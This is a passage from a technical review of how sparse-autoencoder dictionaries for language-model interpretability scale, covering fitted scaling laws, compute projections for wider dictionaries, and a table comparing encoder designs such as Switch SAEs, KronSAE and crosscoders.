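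Wider SAEs do not always perform better, however. He et al. found that SAEs with 65,536 features on attention outputs preserved Qwen3-1.7B's predictions less reliably than SAEs with 16,384 features at the same sparsity. They suggest feature splitting and absorption as possible causes. In Gemma Scope 2, by contrast, wider SAEs reconstructed activations better, and the extra width did not significantly change how interpretable their features were.

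The London borough test would give a more direct comparison. Researchers could take an open model that can list all the boroughs and check how many boroughs have their own neuron, a small readable group of neurons, or a feature in a wide dictionary. If small groups of neurons covered nearly all of them, there would be much less reason to train a dictionary with a billion features.

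## How far do these designs bend the projected cost curves?

A design that cuts encoding compute by a factor of 64 would let a team train about 12 times as many features with the same encoding compute. Under a scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted on GPT-4 activations, widening a dictionary of 16.8 million features by that factor of 12 would lower its reconstruction error from 0.30 to about 0.27. These figures and the projections that follow are calculated, not measured, because nobody has trained the dictionaries they describe.

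### The law fitted on GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of different widths and sparsities until they converged, meaning that further training barely lowered the error. They then fitted the normalized error with this formula:

L(M, k) = exp(a + b_k ln k + b_M ln M + g ln k ln M) + exp(z + e ln k)

The constants are a = −0.50, b_k = 0.26, b_M = −0.017, g = −0.042, z = −1.32 and e = −0.085. The part that contains M is the reducible error, which shrinks as the dictionary grows. The part without M is the irreducible error, which would remain at any width. With k = 32, the formula simplifies to

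L = 1.49 · M^(−0.163) + 0.199.

Halving the reducible error therefore takes about 71 times as many features (2^(1/0.163)). The table shows the law's predictions at several widths, with the compute needed to train a dense encoder to convergence.

| Features | Reducible error | Total error | Encoding compute, relative to 16.8 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.220 | 0.419 | 1/3,000 |
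| 1.05 million | 0.157 | 0.356 | 1/97 |
| 16.8 million | 0.100 | 0.299 | 1 |
| 209 million | 0.066 | 0.265 | 64 |
| 1.07 billion | 0.051 | 0.250 | 955 |

At 16.8 million features, two-thirds of the error is already irreducible. Gao and colleagues did not at first see why any error should be irreducible, but including an irreducible term made their fits substantially better. One explanation they offer is that activations contain some unstructured noise, which a dictionary can hardly compress.

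The fit excludes the paper's own 16-million-feature SAE, which did not converge, so the values from 16.8 million features upward are extrapolations. The law also applies only when k is small, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions.

### What a 64-fold saving buys

A wider dictionary needs more compute per token and more tokens. On GPT-4, the number of tokens to convergence grew roughly as M^0.65, where M is the dictionary width. A dense encoder's compute per token grows in proportion to M, so its total compute grows roughly as M^1.65.

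If a new design cuts the encoding compute by a factor of 64, the same budget allows 64^(1/1.65), or about 12.4, times as many features. The reducible error then falls by a factor of 12.4^0.163, or about 1.5, from 0.100 to 0.066. KronSAE's encoder with m = n = 4 only halves the arithmetic, which allows 1.5 times as many features and lowers the reducible error by about 7%.

Allowing more active features lowers the error at least as much. At 16.8 million features, raising k from 32 to 64 lowers the predicted error from 0.30 to 0.26 and, with sparse kernels, adds almost no arithmetic. But a researcher then has to read 64 features for each token instead of 32. A 64-fold saving at k = 64, the sparsity of the running example, would lower the error further, to 0.23.

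Reconstruction error may be the wrong thing to project, however, because the main reason to want a very wide dictionary is to find rare concepts. If the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had 12.4 times as many live features, a concept that appears once in about 150 million tokens would have an even chance of getting its own feature, compared with once in about 12 million now. Reaching a billion live features would take about 23 times as much compute as that dictionary did, down from about 1,500 times. That is still a lot of compute, but the improvement is much larger than a drop in error from 0.30 to 0.27 suggests.

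### Shifting the curve or changing its slope

Most of the savings in earlier sections are constant factors, such as the roughly 64-fold cut in encoding compute from a hierarchical SAE with 64 children per parent. On a log-log plot of compute against width, a constant factor lowers the line without changing its slope. Each further halving of the error therefore still requires the same proportional increase in compute as before.

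With a product-key encoder, or a router with the best number of experts, encoding compute per token grows only with the square root of M. Total encoding compute then grows as M^0.5 × M^0.65 = M^1.15.

| Encoder | Growth of total compute | Extra features from 64 times the budget | Budget to halve the reducible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | M^1.65 | 12 times | 1,140 times |
| Dense, made 64 times cheaper | M^1.65 | 12 times | 1,140 times |
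| Square-root | M^1.15 | 37 times | 135 times |
| Free, leaving only the collection of activations | M^0.65 | 600 times | 16 times |

At 16.8 million features, the square-root encoder also takes about 2,000 times less arithmetic than a dense encoder. With the same amount of arithmetic as the dense encoder, it could encode about 760 times as many features, or 12.7 billion, with a predicted error of 0.23.

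Nobody could train that dictionary at present. Its parameters and optimizer state would take 3.3 petabytes, enough to fill about 42,000 GPUs with 80 GB each. It would also need 74 times as many training tokens. If the subject model had 100 billion active parameters, collecting activations for those tokens would take about 31 times as much compute as the original run, including its dense encoder.

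A team can flatten the curve by keeping every expert at 131,072 features and adding more experts as the dictionary grows. This avoids the square-root optimum, whose small experts waste space on duplicate features. Going from 16.8 million to 1.07 billion features would increase the number of experts from 128 to 8,192, but the encoder's arithmetic per token would rise by only 6%, because the encoder still searches only one expert per token. The router takes little compute until there are tens of thousands of experts.

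### The compute spent on collecting activations

With a subject model of 100 billion active parameters, an encoder that needed no compute would reduce the total in the running example by a factor of only 2.4, because the team would still have to collect the activations.

This limit also reduces the benefit of a 64-fold saving in encoding, because every increase in width requires more tokens, and each of those tokens has to pass through the subject model. With the same total compute as before, a team can train 3.4 times as many features, rather than 12.4 times. A square-root encoder would raise the number only to 3.8, so its better slope makes almost no difference at this width.

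Sharing the activations among several SAEs relaxes the limit. The predicted errors in the table are for k = 32 and start at 0.299 in every row.

| Source of activations | Collection FLOPs per training token | Most a free encoder can save | Extra features from a 64-fold encoder saving | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh activations for one SAE | 2.0 × 10¹¹ | 2.4 times | 3.4 times | 0.281 |
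| Two passes over stored activations | 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 3.7 times | 5.5 times | 0.275 |
| Five SAEs sharing stored activations | 4.0 × 10¹⁰ | 7.9 times | 8.7 times | 0.269 |
| Ten SAEs on ten layers | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ | 15 times | 10.4 times | 0.267 |
| Activations already on disk | none | no limit | 12.4 times | 0.265 |

Google DeepMind's first large SAE release, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), shows that sharing activations between training runs works in practice. The team stored about 20 pebibytes of activations and trained SAEs with several sparsity levels on the same data. They calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than regenerating them once. Several training jobs read from a shared server, which avoided fetching the same data from disk for each one. They add that generating activations during training makes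 more sense when disk space is short or when a team already knows exactly which settings it wants.

A single SAE can also reuse its own training data. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, held the total number of training tokens fixed and varied how many were unique. In the main experiment, they trained 96 SAEs with 16,000 to 128,000 features on activations from the middle of Llama 3.1 8B. Quality rose quickly as they added unique activations and then levelled off. Beyond that point, repeating stored activations worked nearly as well as collecting new ones and cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64.

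At those widths, reuse saves more compute than a better encoder could. Running Llama to its middle layer takes about 8 × 10⁹ FLOPs per token, while scoring 131,072 features takes 1.1 × 10⁹. Eight passes over the same activations would reduce the total by a factor of 4.4. A free encoder would reduce it by a factor of 1.13. (Koriagin and colleagues give the formula behind this comparison but did not measure running times.)

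Reusing activations should help less as dictionaries grow. The number of unique activations needed grew roughly in proportion to width, from 20 million for the narrowest dictionary to 160 million for the widest. If that continued, a dictionary of 16.8 million features would need about 20 billion unique activations. That is half of the 40 billion tokens that OpenAI used, so a run of that length could pass over its data only twice. Koriagin and colleagues' fitted law shows the same trend, with each doubling of width cutting the number of useful repeats by about 31%.

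Collecting activations limits the savings much less at much greater widths. With 1.07 billion features, dense scoring takes 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOPs per token, about 88 times as much as running the subject model. An encoder that used no compute would cut the total by a factor of 89, even for a single SAE with fresh activations. Reducing encoder compute therefore matters most for dictionaries far wider than any that exist.

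### How well do the exponents hold up?

The projections depend on two exponents, 0.65 for tokens and 0.163 for error. Gao and colleagues say their individual fits are noisy, especially on GPT-4, because they tried only a coarse range of learning rates. The token exponent was 0.6 on GPT-2 small.

Anthropic's results are broadly compatible. "Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning", a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), examines how to divide a compute budget between features and training steps for SAEs on a four-layer language model. Templeton and colleagues repeated the analysis on Claude 3 Sonnet. The loss fell roughly as a power of compute, and the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. This implies that compute grows more slowly than the square of width, as it does with an exponent of 1.65. The agreement is loose, because Anthropic looked for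 the lowest loss within a budget, while Gao and colleagues' token exponent describes training to convergence.

The error exponent is less secure because it comes from one layer of one model. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted a separate law to each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 of Google's published SAEs. Extra width helped much less at some layers than at others. The exponent was low in the middle of the network and peaked about five-sixths of the way through, where it came within 0.03 of the 0.181 that Gao and colleagues' law gives for k = 50. Gao and colleagues measured GPT-4 at the same relative depth, so their law may be too optimistic for the middle layers, where Anthropic trained its 34-million-feature dictionary. If the exponent there were 0.10, for example, 12.4 times as many features would lower the reducible error by 22% instead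 of 34%.

Zaher and colleagues trace the differences to the shape of the set of activations at each layer. They measured its intrinsic dimension (the number of directions in which activations vary locally) and its curvature (how far the set bends away from a flat surface). In Gemma 2 9B, one measure of curvature accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent across layers. The effects of dimension and curvature are hard to separate in a real model, so the researchers also trained SAEs on 150 artificial datasets in which the two varied independently. Higher dimension mainly slowed the improvement with width, and higher curvature mainly raised the error that remained in the widest SAEs. The SAEs reconstructed flat datasets almost perfectly.

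The irreducible error may have a cause other than noise, because a sum of a few fixed directions can only approximate a curved set. A more efficient encoder doesn't change that. The evidence from Gemma is weaker than the evidence from the artificial tests, because only six layers had enough different widths to estimate the irreducible error.

Uneven training also affects the Gemma exponents. Google trained its SAEs with 16,384 features on 4 billion tokens and those with a million features on 16 billion. By the GPT-4 trend, the wider SAEs would have needed 15 times as many tokens as the narrower ones, rather than four times, to be equally close to convergence. Undertraining may therefore explain some of the apparent weakness of extra width.

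Koriagin and colleagues' law gives a very different forecast. Converted from explained variance to error, it has a floor of 0.24 at k = 32, and the part that depends on width shrinks as M^(−0.486). Halving that part takes about four times as many features, instead of 71 times as many. At 16.8 million features it would be only 0.003, so widening the dictionary further would hardly lower the error. The widest SAE in that study had only eight times as many features as the narrowest, too small a range to distinguish a steep curve with a high floor from a shallow one with a low floor. The OpenAI and Koriagin forecasts differ on how much reducible error remains, but in both, an encoder that uses less compute could not remove most of the error at this width.

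### Do the extra features find new concepts?

Gao and colleagues themselves object to comparing errors across widths. A wider SAE can convey more information through its choice of active features, so it can lower the error without describing the activation any better. Specifying which 32 of 16.8 million features are active takes about 650 bits, while specifying 32 of 209 million takes about 767, or 18% more for the same k. Anthropic's note also warns that the link between loss and useful features is imperfect and may break down at large enough scale.

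In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) explain how a dictionary could keep lowering its error as it grows while finding few new concepts. A feature manifold is a concept that takes more than one dimension to represent. For instance, a cyclical concept might occupy a circle, with each point standing for a position in the cycle.

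Suppose a concept lies on a circle of radius 1 and the SAE can use only one feature for it at a time. The average squared error is 0.18 with four evenly spaced directions, 0.05 with eight, and 0.006 with 24. Going from 8 to 24 directions thus lowers the error by about 0.0028 per added feature on every token where the concept occurs. If the concept occurs on 1% of tokens, each added direction reduces the training loss as much as a new feature for an equally strong concept that occurs once in 36,000 tokens. Training would therefore favor adding these directions over adding features for equally strong concepts that are rarer than that.

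Training soon stops adding features to a circle, because the error falls with the inverse square of their number. In this example, it would stop at about 400 directions once the alternative was a concept found on one token in a billion. Manifolds with more dimensions can take many more features. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from the surfaces of spheres, the loss for the higher-dimensional spheres kept falling up to at least 10,000 features.

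Their general model assumes that the i-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that giving n features to one concept leaves a loss proportional to n^−β. The training problem is then to divide M features among the concepts so that the total loss is as low as possible. There are two outcomes:

- If α < β, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to M, and the loss falls as M^−α.
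- If β < α, the number of concepts found grows only as M^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the loss falls as M^−β.

In a simulation with α = 0.5 and a single very common manifold, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

A smooth error curve is consistent with either outcome. If the exponent of 0.163 measured on GPT-4 is α, a dictionary with 12.4 times as many features would represent 12.4 times as many concepts. If the exponent is β and α is 0.5, the same dictionary would represent only about seven times as many concepts, with the same error curve.

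Michaud and colleagues leave open which case describes real SAEs. They estimate α at about 0.5 to 0.7 from how often Gemma Scope features fire, but the slopes they report, −0.57 and −0.74, would make α negative, because the slope in their formula is −(1+α). Their best argument against heavy waste is that a real concept usually varies in strength as well as position. When they added such variation to their artificial data, the SAEs stopped at about two features per dimension and combined them to represent every point. They also found few near-identical features in Gemma Scope, where heavy waste on a manifold should have produced many.

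A separate problem is that rare concepts have few training examples. If tokens grow as M^0.65, going from 16.8 million to 1.07 billion features multiplies the tokens by 15 and leaves each feature with about a quarter as many examples on average. If the smaller run used OpenAI's 40 billion tokens, the larger would use about 600 billion, and a concept found once in a billion tokens would appear about 600 times. Keeping the number of examples per feature constant would require 2.6 trillion tokens. Compute with a dense encoder would then grow as the square of width, and a 64-fold saving would allow eight times as many features instead of 12.4.

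Koriagin and colleagues point out that replaying stored activations cannot supply the missing examples. A concept that occurs once in a billion activations has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of a billion, however many times the SAE sees that sample. Their test counts a sample as large enough if explained variance falls short by no more than half a percentage point, and an SAE could miss many rare concepts and still be within that margin.

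### Are routed features worth as much as ordinary ones?

The projections treat every feature as equally useful, whatever the encoder, but a Switch SAE needs more features than an ordinary SAE to reach the same error. Mudide and colleagues expect this gap to become too small to notice in large dictionaries, though they tested only small models.

A moderate gap would not change the result much. If a tenth of the features in a routed dictionary were duplicates, a 64-fold saving would still lower the reducible error by 32% instead of 34%. If each routed feature were worth only half an ordinary one, the reduction would be 26%. With activations already on disk, routing would stop helping only if a routed feature were worth less than 8% of an ordinary one. For a single SAE with fresh activations, where the saving allows only 3.4 times as many features, this threshold rises to 29%.

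Xu and colleagues found no advantage from a Switch SAE at equal compute, so their small experts don't meet that threshold. Large experts should do better, but nobody has measured how useful a routed feature is in a dictionary of many millions of features.

Matryoshka training instead raises the projected compute. Nabeshima's results suggest that a Matryoshka SAE has to be 2.5 times as wide as an ordinary SAE to match its error. By the GPT-4 trend, that would take about 4.5 times the encoding compute. Part of that gap comes from feature absorption in the ordinary SAE, so the figure overstates the real compute penalty.

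### The designs side by side

The table compares the designs at a fixed number of features, M. N is the number of experts, e the number of active experts, L the number of layers and G the number of layer groups. Parameter counts are relative to an ordinary SAE of the same width, or to separate dictionaries at each layer for designs that cover several layers. The quality results come from different models and measures, so they cannot be used to rank the designs.

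| Design and main source | Candidates per token | Parameters | Measured quality loss | Largest scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse kernels, Gao and colleagues | M | same | none expected, since they skip only zeros | 16 million features, GPT-4 |
| Switch SAE, Mudide and colleagues | M/N, plus N router scores | about the same | higher error than TopK at equal width | 196,608 features, GPT-2 small |
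| Scale SAE, Xu and colleagues | eM/N, plus N router scores | about the same | unknown, no ordinary SAE of equal width for comparison | 24,576 features, GPT-2 small |
| Dictionary for each of the model's experts, Bistras and Johnson | M/16 | same | none, 52% of variance explained against 48% for the wide control | 65,536 features, Gemma 4 26B-A4B |
| KronSAE, Kurochkin and colleagues | M, from a smaller set of shared detectors | 75% with m = n = 4 | under 1% of explained variance in the main tests | 262,144 features, Pythia-410M |
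| Product-key transcoder, EleutherAI | k² sums, from 2√M detectors | about half | higher error at equal width | about 295,000 features, SmolLM 2 135M |
| Expander SAE, Mendoza-Smith | M, each reading s of d coordinates | s/2d | loss recovered 0.83 against 0.98 with s = 7 | 16,384 features, Qwen2.5-3B |
| Hierarchical SAE, Muchane and colleagues | all parents, plus the children of k parents | 14% to 32% in the running example | matched an ordinary SAE with about a sixteenth as many features | about 524,000 child features, Gemma 2-2B |
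| Matryoshka SAE, Bussmann and colleagues | M | same | 70% of variance explained against 72% | 1 million features, Gemma 3 27B |
| One SAE at every layer, Lawson and colleagues | M at each layer | 1/L | little or none against single-layer SAEs | 65,536 features, Pythia-410M |
| SAE for each group of layers, Ghilardi and colleagues | M for each group | G/L | about 1.5 points more variance unexplained | six groups covering 16 layers, Pythia-1B |
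| RouteSAE, Shi and colleagues | M at one chosen layer | about 1/L | error 0.18 against 0.15 for a single-layer SAE, on different activations | 16,384 features, Llama-3.2-1B |
| Crosscoder, Lindsey and colleagues | M, each reading L layers | same as L SAEs of width M | about twice the compute for the same loss | 18-layer research model |
| Weakly causal crosscoder, Lindsey and colleagues | M, each reading one layer | (L + 3)/4 times as many | needs three to four times as many features as a full crosscoder | four layers of Gemma 3 27B |
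| fmxcoder, Demou and colleagues | M, from shared components | from one-eighth of a crosscoder's to the same | close to separate SAEs at full size, about 40% more error at one-eighth | 16,384 features, eight layers of Gemma 2-2B |
| Cross-layer transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues | M across all layers | (L + 3)/4 times as many | lower error at equal width, but can skip steps the model takes | 30 million features, Claude 3.5 Haiku |
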